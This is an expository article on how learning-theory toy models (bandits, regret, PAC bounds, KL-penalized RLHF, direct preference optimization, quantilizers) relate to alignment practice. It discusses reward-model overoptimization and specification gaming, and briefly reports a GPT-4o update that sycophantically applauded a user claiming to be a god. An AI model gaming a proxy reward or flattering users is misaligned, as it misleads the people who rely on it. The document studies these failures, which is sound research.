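# What formal learning-theory toy models have contributed to alignment practice

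## Learning theory, toy models and what counts as a contribution

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies what a program can learn from data, how much data it needs, and how badly it may perform while learning. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users actually want. Since about 2015, a number of researchers have applied learning theory to alignment by restating worries about AI systems in toy models and proving theorems about them. A toy model is a small mathematical world in which every quantity has an exact definition. It deliberately leaves out nearly everything about a real system so that researchers can prove things about what remains. Judging whether these theorems have helped the engineers who train and deploy AI systems requires some vocabulary from learning theory, an outline of how developers train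 language models, and a standard for what counts as help.

### Decisions, regret and adversaries

The smallest of these worlds is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. A learner faces a fixed set of options, picks one in each round, and sees only that option's payoff. The choice does not affect the situation in later rounds. A doctor with three untested treatments and a long line of similar patients faces this problem. The treatment that looks best so far is probably good for the next patient, but the doctor can learn more about the others only by trying them. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) treats this tension between exploring and exploiting as the core of the subject. If the doctor also sees each patient's history before choosing, the problem becomes a contextual bandit.

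Theorists score a learner by its regret, the gap between what it achieved and what some comparator would have achieved. For the plain bandit the comparator is the best single option. Write $\mu^*$ for that option's average payoff and $\mu_{j(t)}$ for the average payoff of the option chosen in round $t$. The regret after $T$ rounds, as *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) defines it, is then

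$$R_T = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_{j(t)}.$$

A doctor who gives 100 patients a treatment that cures half of them, when another would have cured 60%, has a regret of ten cures. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average regret per round approaches zero. A regret of $\sqrt{T}$, for example, is 100 after 10,000 rounds, or one hundredth per round. Sublinear regret is the field's standard measure of success. But Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the average can approach zero even if a single mistake is arbitrarily harmful, so the standard makes sense only if the learner can recover from every mistake.

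In a Markov decision process, actions affect what comes next. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the example of a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. The physics of the room determines how each state and action lead to the next state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and reinforcement learning is the search for a policy that collects a lot of reward over time.

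Online learning drops a different assumption, that the world behaves in a regular way. The learner must predict each answer before seeing it, and an adversary who knows the learner's method may choose the answers. The comparator is now the best fixed rule in some class $\mathcal{F}$, judged in hindsight. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give a small example of a learner that fails in this setting. The class holds two rules, "always 0" and "always 1", and the learner follows whichever has been right more often, with ties going to 0. An adversary who plays 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on makes this learner wrong in every round, though either rule would have been right about half the time. The learner can avoid this by giving each rule a weight that shrinks exponentially with the rule's past losses, then picking a rule at random in proportion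 to the weights. Over $T$ rounds, its expected regret per round then falls roughly as $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal{F}|/T}$, whatever the adversary does.

### Learning from a sample

PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", concerns a learner that gets all its examples at once. A spam filter trained on a pile of labelled messages is the usual sort of case. The examples must be independent draws from the same distribution as the new cases. Foster and Rakhlin prove a typical guarantee for a finite class of rules and losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the rule that does best on $T$ examples has an expected loss on new cases within

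$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{T}}$$

of the best rule in the class. For a million candidate filters, 10,000 messages and $\delta$ of 1%, this comes to about six percentage points of error. The guarantee lapses if spammers change their habits, because the new messages then come from another distribution.

Most interesting classes contain infinitely many rules, so theorists measure how rich a class is instead of counting its rules. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1 answer "yes" above some cut-off and "no" below it. They can give one point either label, but no threshold answers "yes" on the left of two points and "no" on the right, so their VC dimension is 1. The Littlestone dimension, the counterpart for online learning, is the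 number of mistakes an adversary can force on a deterministic learner even though some rule in the class fits every answer. It is infinite for thresholds, because the adversary can ask about the midpoint of the region where the cut-off may still lie, declare the learner's answer wrong, and repeat this in the half that remains. Plaut and colleagues use this contrast. Sublinear regret against an unrestricted adversary requires a finite Littlestone dimension, while a finite VC dimension is enough if the adversary controls only a sufficiently spread-out distribution of inputs.

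Realizability is the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers. The assumption fails when a learner fits straight lines to data from a curve. In a realizable regression problem, a rule that predicts nearly as well as the best rule in the class is also close to the true relationship. Without realizability, the best rule in the class may be far from the true relationship, so a rule that predicts nearly as well may be too.

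It is doubtful how much of this carries over to modern neural networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the classical theory gives clean guarantees for simple learning systems, but that deep networks generalize better than it can guarantee or explain.

### How developers train language models

Training starts with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. The resulting model mostly just continues text. Lambert gives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B after pretraining only, and the model produces the right name followed by scraps of web text about gambling law and calendars. Instruction tuning then teaches the model to respond to questions by training it to imitate example answers.

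Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, since comparing answers is easier than writing ideal ones. Developers then fit a reward model, a network that assigns each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, so that score differences match the choices people made. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, as

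$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}.$$

If one response scores one point higher than another, people prefer it about 73% of the time. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose method others followed, used comparisons on 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and another 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning.

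Many RLHF methods treat training as a contextual bandit problem, which is familiar in learning theory, as Liu and colleagues note. The prompt is the context, the whole response is one action, the score is its payoff, and the response has no effect on which prompt comes next. This description fits less well when a model works as an agent over many steps, because each action changes what it faces later.

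A newer stage, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, replaces the reward model with an automatic check of whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct or a program passes its tests. The reward is usually 1 or 0. It is less noisy than human judgment, but successes may be rare, and nobody has an automatic check for tact or good advice. The stage used little computing at first; by Lambert's figures, the Chinese company DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours on it for its R1 model, about 5% of the GPU-hours used to pretrain the underlying model. The stage's share of computing has since grown quickly.

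### KL divergence and overoptimization

A reward model yields a proxy reward, $\hat r$, while the designers care about a true reward, $r$, that nobody can write down. The two agree best on the kind of responses people actually compared. To keep the model near that territory, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a base policy $\pi_0$, most often the model as it stood before RLHF. The optimized policy $\pi$ then maximizes

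$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and the divergence is averaged over prompts. This objective has an exact solution, which later became the starting point for a popular training method, direct preference optimization.

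The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, the factor by which the new policy has made a response more or less likely. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio over the new policy's own responses, so it can stay small even when a rare response becomes much more likely. Suppose the base policy gives one disastrous response with probability one in a million, and the new policy gives it with probability one in a thousand while leaving the relative odds of all other responses unchanged. The density ratio for that response is 1,000, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006. A limit on the largest density ratio bounds how much more likely any single response can become, so it protects against rare disastrous responses much better than a limit on the KL divergence does.

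Overoptimization occurs when increasing the proxy reward $\hat r$ lowers the true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this by using a "gold" reward model as the true reward, so that both rewards could be tracked. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarizes the finding in terms of $R(K)$, the true reward of the policy that maximizes $\hat r$ with KL divergence at most $K$. At first $R(K)$ grows like $\sqrt{K}$, then it declines past some point $K^*$.

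PAC learning makes the decline less surprising. High accuracy on held-out comparisons shows that a reward model is accurate on responses like those in the data. Optimization then makes responses that the reward model overrates more common, so the old accuracy figure no longer applies. Something of this kind reached the public in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o left the model so sycophantic that it applauded a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. Lambert suggests that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when it rewards supportiveness over accuracy.

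Most RLHF systems still use a KL penalty, but many developers of reasoning models have dropped it from their long training runs on checkable tasks, where they consider overoptimization a smaller danger. Theorems about the penalty don't apply to those runs.

### Four levels of contribution

Theory of any kind has had only a modest effect on deep learning practice, so an alignment toy model that has changed nothing yet is not unusual. Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about theory, concede that it "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, count about 33 years between the theorem that neural networks can represent any continuous function and the release of ChatGPT.

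Still, learning theory can produce working tools. Foster and Rakhlin list documented deployments of SquareCB, a contextual bandit algorithm, and its exploration rule at Uber, the payments company Adyen and the travel company Expedia. Excusing every toy model on the grounds that theory never gets used would therefore be too generous.

A fair yardstick has four levels:

1. The model names a problem. Engineers gain an exact term for something they had overlooked or run together with something else.
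2. The model predicts or explains a failure. It gives conditions under which the failure should appear, and someone can look for it in trained networks. A prediction made in advance deserves more credit than an explanation fitted to a known curve.
3. The model supplies a method that people use to train or run real systems. A demonstration on a small network in the paper that proposed the method falls short of this.
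4. The model's guarantee holds for the deployed system, because the assumptions of the theorem are true of that system.

It is easy to underrate the difference between using a method and having its guarantee. SquareCB's regret bound assumes realizability, which means that the model class contains the truth. A company can run the algorithm profitably for years without knowing whether this assumption holds, and therefore without knowing whether the bound applies. *Position* (2026), an essay on machine learning research, describes a more general gap between theory and practice, in which theorists often work with stylized models and limiting cases that differ from the most advanced systems. It proposes that researchers treat theory as partial and probe trained models directly.

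Credit for a method also depends on where its users got it. In science, separate groups often reach the same idea independently. *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) cites a list of 148 such cases that the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published in 1922. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) found support in large-scale citation data for the old claim that breakthroughs tend to be made independently by more than one group. So if a theorist proposes a technique and a laboratory adopts something similar four years later, the similarity and timing do not establish that the theorist influenced the laboratory.

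A citation is limited evidence that a theory influenced a method. In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) asked 9,380 authors about 17,154 references in their own papers, and the respondents rated 54% of the references as having had minor or very minor influence on their research choices. Better evidence is an engineer's own account of where a method came from, a derivation that starts from the theorist's formula, or a researcher who worked on both the theory and the system. Without any of these, the engineers may have invented the method independently.

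Sometimes the dates show that a theoretical result did not lead to a practice. According to Lambert's history of the technique, researchers were applying a KL penalty to dialogue systems well before large language models became popular. A theorem proved after that can contribute by showing where the penalty fails, but it cannot be the reason researchers first adopted the penalty.

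## Preference learning as a bandit problem, and direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the clearest case of a toy model becoming a working method. It trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of responses, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) started with the small decision problem that RLHF researchers already used to describe their training. They wrote down its exact solution and used algebra to rearrange it into a training objective.

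### A whole response as one action

That decision problem is the contextual bandit, with the prompt as the context and the whole response as one action. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, also calls its training environment a bandit, because each episode ends after one scored response.

A language model writes its response one token at a time, but treating the whole response as a single action is reasonable because nothing outside the model intervenes between tokens and the score arrives only at the end. The number of possible actions is then enormous. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had a version of GPT-2 write 24-token continuations from a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about $10^{113}$ different actions. Unlike a doctor choosing among three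 treatments, who can try each one many times, a language model can try only a tiny fraction of its possible responses, so what it learns from those has to carry over to the rest.

### Learning from comparisons

In a standard bandit problem, the learner receives a numerical reward for each choice, whereas RLHF starts from judgments that one response is better than another. Theorists call the corresponding problem a dueling bandit. Yue, Broder and colleagues introduced it in 2009 in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, with search engines in mind. Users rarely rate a page of results, but if the engine mixes the results of two ranking methods on one page, their clicks show which method they prefer.

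In each round the learner picks two of $K$ options and sees which one wins. Option $b$ beats option $b'$ with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon(b,b')$, where $\varepsilon(b,b')$ is the margin of $b$ over $b'$. The regret for the round is the sum of the best option's margins over the two chosen. Yue and colleagues' algorithm keeps a favourite, compares it with every remaining rival, and drops a rival once there is strong enough evidence that it is worse. If a rival proves better, it becomes the new favourite. The expected regret over $T$ rounds grows as $(K/\varepsilon)\log T$, where $\varepsilon$ is the best option's margin over the second best, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With $10^{113}$ options the bound is too large to be useful, so language models need further structure.

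The proof also assumes that the options have a consistent order from best to worst, and that the margins fit this order. The Bradley–Terry model (1952) meets these conditions. It gives each option a positive strength $\mu$, and option $i$ beats option $j$ with probability $\mu_i/(\mu_i+\mu_j)$. Setting $\mu = e^r$, where $r$ is the option's score, gives the formula that RLHF uses to convert scores into choice probabilities. Elo chess ratings are based on the same idea.

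RLHF probably does not descend from dueling bandits. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to people's choices between short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They credited their approach to earlier work on reinforcement learning from human preferences, and the formula for their model to Bradley and Terry. Rafailov and colleagues discuss dueling bandits as related work, and note that dueling-bandit algorithms request comparisons as they learn, whereas RLHF typically learns from a fixed batch.

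In the Bradley–Terry model, only differences between scores affect the predicted choices, as Liu and colleagues emphasize, so the scores are partly undetermined. Adding five points to the score of every response to a prompt changes no predictions. The model also predicts near-certain choices when the difference is large, but people make mistakes even in clear cases, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of the answers were random. People also often disagree with one another. The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed about 73% of the time.

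### The exact solution

Suppose the rewards are known. The RLHF objective is then expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base policy $\pi_0$. For a single prompt, which the notation can omit, it is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

Both sums are averages over the policy's own responses, so they combine. Writing $r(y)$ as $\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$ gives

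$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z$, turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

In terms of this new distribution, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

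The policy can't affect $Z$, which depends only on the base policy and the rewards. A KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies each base probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. The calculation can treat each prompt separately because, under the bandit assumption, no response affects which prompt comes next.

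In a simple example, a prompt has two possible responses with rewards of 0 and 1. The base policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The multipliers are $e^0 = 1$ and $e^2 \approx 7.39$, so the weights are 0.8 and 1.48. Dividing by their sum, 2.28, gives probabilities of about 0.35 and 0.65. This policy scores 0.41 on the objective, compared with 0.20 for the base policy. Always giving the better response scores about 0.195, because the KL penalty slightly exceeds the extra reward. At $\beta = 5$, the optimal policy raises the better response's probability only from 20% to 23%, while at $\beta = 0.1$ it raises it to 99.98%.

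Researchers knew this formula before DPO. Ziegler and colleagues used it in 2019 to check how close reinforcement learning came to the best possible policy in a test with a known reward. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024), a thesis, lists among its contributions a 2022 paper that interprets KL-penalized training as Bayesian inference, with the base policy as the prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence, and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. But nobody could use the formula directly to train a language model, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible response.

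### From the solution to a training method

Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

In the example, the first term is about $-0.41$ for the worse response and $0.59$ for the better one. The second term is $0.41$ for both, and adding it recovers the rewards of 0 and 1. The difference between the two responses is 1 with or without the second term.

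The Bradley–Terry model uses only this difference. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so they share the same $Z(x)$, and subtracting one reward from the other removes it. The quantity that nobody could compute is no longer needed. The probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ now depends only on the optimal policy and the base policy. Replacing the unknown optimal policy with a trainable network $\pi_\theta$ gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

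$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training starts with $\pi_\theta$ equal to $\pi_0$, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted preference is 50%. Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The updates are largest for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues raised one probability and lowered the other without this weighting, the model answered requests for summaries by repeating the word "when" over and over.

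They also proved that the change of variables loses no generality. Two reward functions are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent functions predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy. As long as the base policy gives every response some probability, each group of equivalent functions contains exactly one of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$. A language model and its base policy therefore define a reward model.

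The path from theory to method is unusually well documented. According to the paper's contribution statement, Rafailov derived the objective and proved its properties, and Eric Mitchell wrote the first implementation and ran the first experiments. DPO owes its form to the KL-penalized bandit, since its derivation starts from the theoretical formula for that problem.

### Results and adoption

The first experiments used models with up to six billion parameters. In one test, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward, DPO achieved more reward at every level of KL divergence than PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm then standard in RLHF, even when PPO had direct access to the true reward. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, and human judges preferred DPO to PPO in 58% of comparisons. The evidence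 on dialogue was weaker because Rafailov and colleagues could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat Pythia-2.8B, a small model with no preference training, so they used the best of 128 sampled responses as a rough stand-in for PPO.

DPO soon spread beyond academic experiments. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) names Meta's Llama 3 and the open model OLMo among the larger projects that adopted it. The paper attributes DPO's popularity to convenience, because developers can train on a fixed file of comparisons with ordinary supervised methods. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the same reason. DPO is a third-level contribution on the four-level yardstick, a method that people use to train real systems.

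Theorists still found DPO useful in 2026. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a DPO-style loss to analyse models that repeatedly train on their own judgments. The reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it. With this reward, the closed-form solution raises every probability to a power greater than one and then rescales. When $\beta = 1$, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06. The most probable response becomes more probable whether or not people would like it, so a guarantee about this process does not guarantee alignment. Such papers are also poor evidence of how many current commercial models depend on DPO.

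When developers have the resources for reinforcement learning, DPO may not be the best choice. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) calls RLHF's advantage over DPO a common empirical finding. Fisch and colleagues cite similar evidence, especially for cases where the base policy rarely produces the best responses. Part of the advantage probably comes from fresh data. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues tested one reward model that kept receiving comparisons of the improving policy's responses and another that saw only the original model's responses. For Reddit summaries, human labelers preferred the policy trained with fresh comparisons 71% of the time. For simpler tasks, such as continuing a text in a positive tone, the fresh comparisons made no difference.

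### Preferences that no reward can represent

The derivation of DPO assumes that a single score for each response explains people's choices. A group of people can violate this assumption even if each person is consistent. Suppose a third of users rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of users then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No scores can match all three majorities, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A.

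If each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model that best fits this population gives all three responses the same score. The closed-form solution then returns the base policy unchanged. If that policy gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, a policy that always gives C would win about 62% of comparisons against it.

In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) proposed a target that does not need scores, called a von Neumann winner. They treat the comparison as a game between two players, each of whom chooses a response and tries to win. A von Neumann winner is a randomized policy that wins at least half the time against any opponent. In the example, this policy gives each response a third of the time. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one always exists. How much harm it does to assume scores depends on how often real preferences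 form cycles, and Dudík and colleagues report that problems in which no single option beats all others arise regularly in practice.

### Limited data

DPO can go wrong even if the Bradley–Terry model is true, because real datasets often contain only one judgment of each pair. If that judgment favours $y_w$, the data contain no example of anyone choosing $y_l$, so the loss keeps falling as the predicted preference for $y_w$ approaches 100%. Reaching 100% would require an infinite difference in reward. Fisch and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which no response appears in more than one pair and the model can adjust each response's probability separately. Every policy that minimizes the loss then gives the rejected responses zero probability for any positive $\beta$, although $\beta$ can slow the approach to this outcome.

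DPO can also make preferred responses less likely, because its loss depends only on the relative change in the two probabilities. Suppose training makes a preferred response 100 times less likely and the rejected response 10,000 times less likely. At $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original DPO experiments, the predicted probability that people favor the preferred response rises from 50% to 61%, so the loss falls. The lost probability goes to other responses, possibly ones that nobody has judged.

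Ordinary RLHF computes the KL penalty on responses sampled from the current model, so the penalty rises if the model starts to produce strange responses more often. DPO lacks this safeguard because it compares the model with the base policy only on the responses in its dataset. The two methods share an optimum when the data are unlimited and cover every response, but they can behave very differently on a finite dataset.

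To remedy this, Fisch and colleagues bring back an explicit reward model, which developers can regularize, and train the language model to match the reward model's score differences. This method did about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and better on biased data. Another remedy, χ²-preference optimization, adds a stricter divergence to the KL term.

### Agents that act over many steps

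$Z(x)$ cancels only if the two responses answer the same prompt and nothing unpredictable happens while they are being produced. An agent that browses websites or places orders meets a new situation after every action. If its environment always reacts in the same way, one can treat a whole run as one long response and the algebra still works, but it fails if the environment's reactions are random.

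For example, suppose an agent sends the same order to a shop in two separate runs. The item is in stock in the first run and sold out in the second, and a judge prefers the successful run. The agent's actions were identical, so the two probability ratios in the DPO loss are equal and the predicted preference is 50%, however the developers train the model. If the two orders differed slightly in wording, DPO would train the model to favor the wording used in the successful run, even though that run succeeded by luck.

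Comparisons can still be useful for such agents. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips of behaviour lasting one or two seconds, and fitted a reward for each step so that the total reward for each clip predicted which one people chose. A reinforcement learning algorithm then maximized the predicted reward over many runs, which averages out luck. Their reward model could also account for the environment's response, whereas the reward in DPO depends only on how likely the agent was to act as it did.

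### Is the objective itself justified?

*Beyond RLHF* challenges the starting point of the derivation, the RLHF objective. It notes that theorists usually prove that a method approaches the policy that maximizes this objective, and it calls such a result a tautology because the proof gives no reason to want that policy. It also describes a dilemma about $\beta$. With more data, a learner should normally rely less on its initial model, so $\beta$ should shrink towards zero. But the closed-form solution then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, which makes a poor language model. Keeping $\beta$ above zero avoids this but constrains the model however much data it has.

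One reply comes from earlier work by Ziegler and colleagues, who asked people to judge style and used the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, not only to compensate for scarce data. The base policy was part of their definition of a good response, so there was no reason for its influence to vanish as the data grew. Korbak's Bayesian interpretation supports a similar reply, because it treats a spread of responses as the intended result. These replies work only if the base policy has qualities worth keeping. They don't show how large $\beta$ should be, or that the optimal policy is good when the reward model is wrong.

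The alternative in *Beyond RLHF* starts from an ideal language model $\pi^*$ and assumes that people prefer responses which this model would give more often:

$$\text{odds that } a \text{ beats } b = \left(\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)}\right)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

The goal is now to recover $\pi^*$, and the paper proves that the error, measured as a KL divergence, shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ comparisons. One of its three training objectives is the RLHF objective plus a term that rewards variety, which keeps the policy from collapsing onto one response as $\beta$ approaches zero. The paper therefore partly defends RLHF as well as criticising it. It also derives a better guarantee for this objective than for the one that corresponds to DPO, which is consistent with experimental results.

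The proofs assume that the ideal model is among the models the learner considers (realizability) and that the labelled responses represent the ideal model's responses well enough. The assumed link between preference and probability is also open to doubt. Suppose the ideal model spreads half its probability evenly over 1,000 excellent wordings of an answer and gives one dull stock phrase 1%. Each excellent wording then has a probability of 0.05%, so with $\gamma = 1$ the assumption implies that people prefer the stock phrase to any one of them by 20 to 1. A smaller $\gamma$ weakens this preference but does not reverse it.

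## Quantilizers: sampling from the best part of a trusted distribution

The derivation of DPO assumes that the reward describes what people want. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers for cases where it does not. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of a system meant to make money on the stock market. Its proxy reward includes profits but not the damage from a market crash, so a system that maximizes the proxy may cause a crash if doing so is profitable. A quantilizer picks at random from the better part of a base policy that its designers trust, such as the trades that human traders make.

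### The definition and the cost bound

A $q$-quantilizer ranks actions by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the base policy's probability, and samples from that fraction. With $q = 0.1$, it samples from the tenth of the base policy's behaviour with the highest proxy reward. With $q = 1$, it is the base policy. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer that always chooses the highest-scoring action the base policy ever takes.

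Sometimes the cut-off splits an action's probability. Suppose the base policy takes three actions, listed from best to worst, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.85. At $q = 0.1$ the quantilizer keeps all of the first action's probability and half of the second's. It multiplies both by ten so that they sum to one, and takes each of these two actions half the time.

This multiplication by $1/q$ is the source of the safety guarantee. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base policy $\pi_0$, so the density ratio is at most $1/q$. Let $c(a)$ be the hidden cost of action $a$, the amount by which the proxy reward overrates it, and assume that this is never negative. Writing $Q_q$ for the quantilizer,

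$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c] = \sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\pi_0(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c].$$

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most ten times the base policy's expected hidden cost, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. The proof uses no information about which actions are costly.

Suppose the base policy chooses among 10,000 actions with equal probability. One action ranks first on the proxy reward but causes 1,000,000 units of hidden harm. The others cause no harm.

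| Policy | Chance of the costly action | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.1$ | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.01$ | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| Maximizer | Certain | 1,000,000 |

Both quantilizers exactly reach their bounds because the harmful action ranks first. If it ranked 5,000th, neither would take it, and both would be safer than the base policy.

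The example also shows that the base policy's expected cost is hard to measure. Someone who watched the base policy make 1,000 decisions would have a 90% chance of seeing no cost, and might conclude that the policy was harmless.

### Why no other policy has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal when designers want the best guarantee on expected true reward but know only that the hidden cost is never negative and that its average under the base policy is at most $k$. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a proof in which, in effect, an adversary sees the policy and then chooses the costs.

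Suppose a policy's density ratio relative to the base policy $\pi_0$ is largest at action $a^*$, where it equals $t$. The adversary can assign a cost of $k/\pi_0(a^*)$ to $a^*$ and zero to every other action. The base policy's expected cost is then $k$, while the other policy's is $tk$. If the other policy sometimes takes an action that the base policy never takes, the adversary can make that action's cost arbitrarily large without changing the base policy's expected cost. A policy's largest density ratio therefore determines how large its expected hidden cost can be.

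It remains to find the policy with the highest expected proxy reward among those whose density ratio never exceeds $1/q$. Such a policy gives the best action as much probability as the limit allows, then does the same for the next best, and continues until the probabilities sum to one. This is the $q$-quantilizer. Its expected true reward is at least

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[\hat r] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

The theorem does not specify $q$, so the designers must choose it. Suppose the base policy's proxy rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and $k$ is 0.5. At $q = 0.1$ the quantilizer has an average proxy reward of 95 and a hidden cost of at most 5, so it guarantees a true reward of 90, the most any policy can guarantee here. The base policy guarantees only 49.5, as does a 0.01-quantilizer, whose average proxy reward is 99.5 but whose hidden cost could be 50. At $q = 0.001$ the guarantee falls to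 about −400.

Choosing well requires a reasonable estimate of $k$. If $k$ were really 50, the 0.1-quantilizer's hidden cost could be 500, and the best choice would be to imitate the base policy.

Carey points out that many ways of mixing imitation with optimization lack this protection. For example, an algorithm might score each action by a weighted sum of its proxy reward and its similarity to human behaviour, then always take the action with the highest score. If there is a continuum of actions, the base policy gives any single action zero probability. The density ratio and the possible loss are then both unbounded, so the quantilizer has to randomize to keep its guarantee.

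### Hidden benefits as well as hidden costs

A proxy reward can also underrate actions. Suppose a clinic scores its doctors by the number of patients they see per hour. A doctor who sometimes spends an extra half hour with a patient and discovers a cancer does a lot of good that the score doesn't count. A quantilizer that imitates the fastest tenth of appointments would lose this benefit.

Carey generalized Taylor's model to cover such cases and called the result the robust reward problem. The true reward is the sum of an explicit reward, which the designers wrote down, and an implicit reward, which they did not. The system uses a distribution of human demonstrations as its base policy. The demonstrations are "$k$-adequate" if their average implicit reward is at least $-k$. This condition reflects the idea that a teacher who leaves something out of the instructions should demonstrate it properly.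 The best strategy depends on the possible range of the implicit reward.

If the implicit reward is at most $c$ for every action, quantilizing still gives the best guarantee, but a weaker one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[\hat r] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,c.$$

The last term is needed because hidden benefits in ordinary behaviour can offset hidden costs in the actions that the quantilizer selects. With $q = 0.1$, $k = 0.5$ and $c = 1$, nine tenths of the demonstrations could each have an implicit reward of 1. The top tenth could then average −14 and the overall average would still be −0.5. The term lowers the guarantee in the earlier example from 90 to 81.

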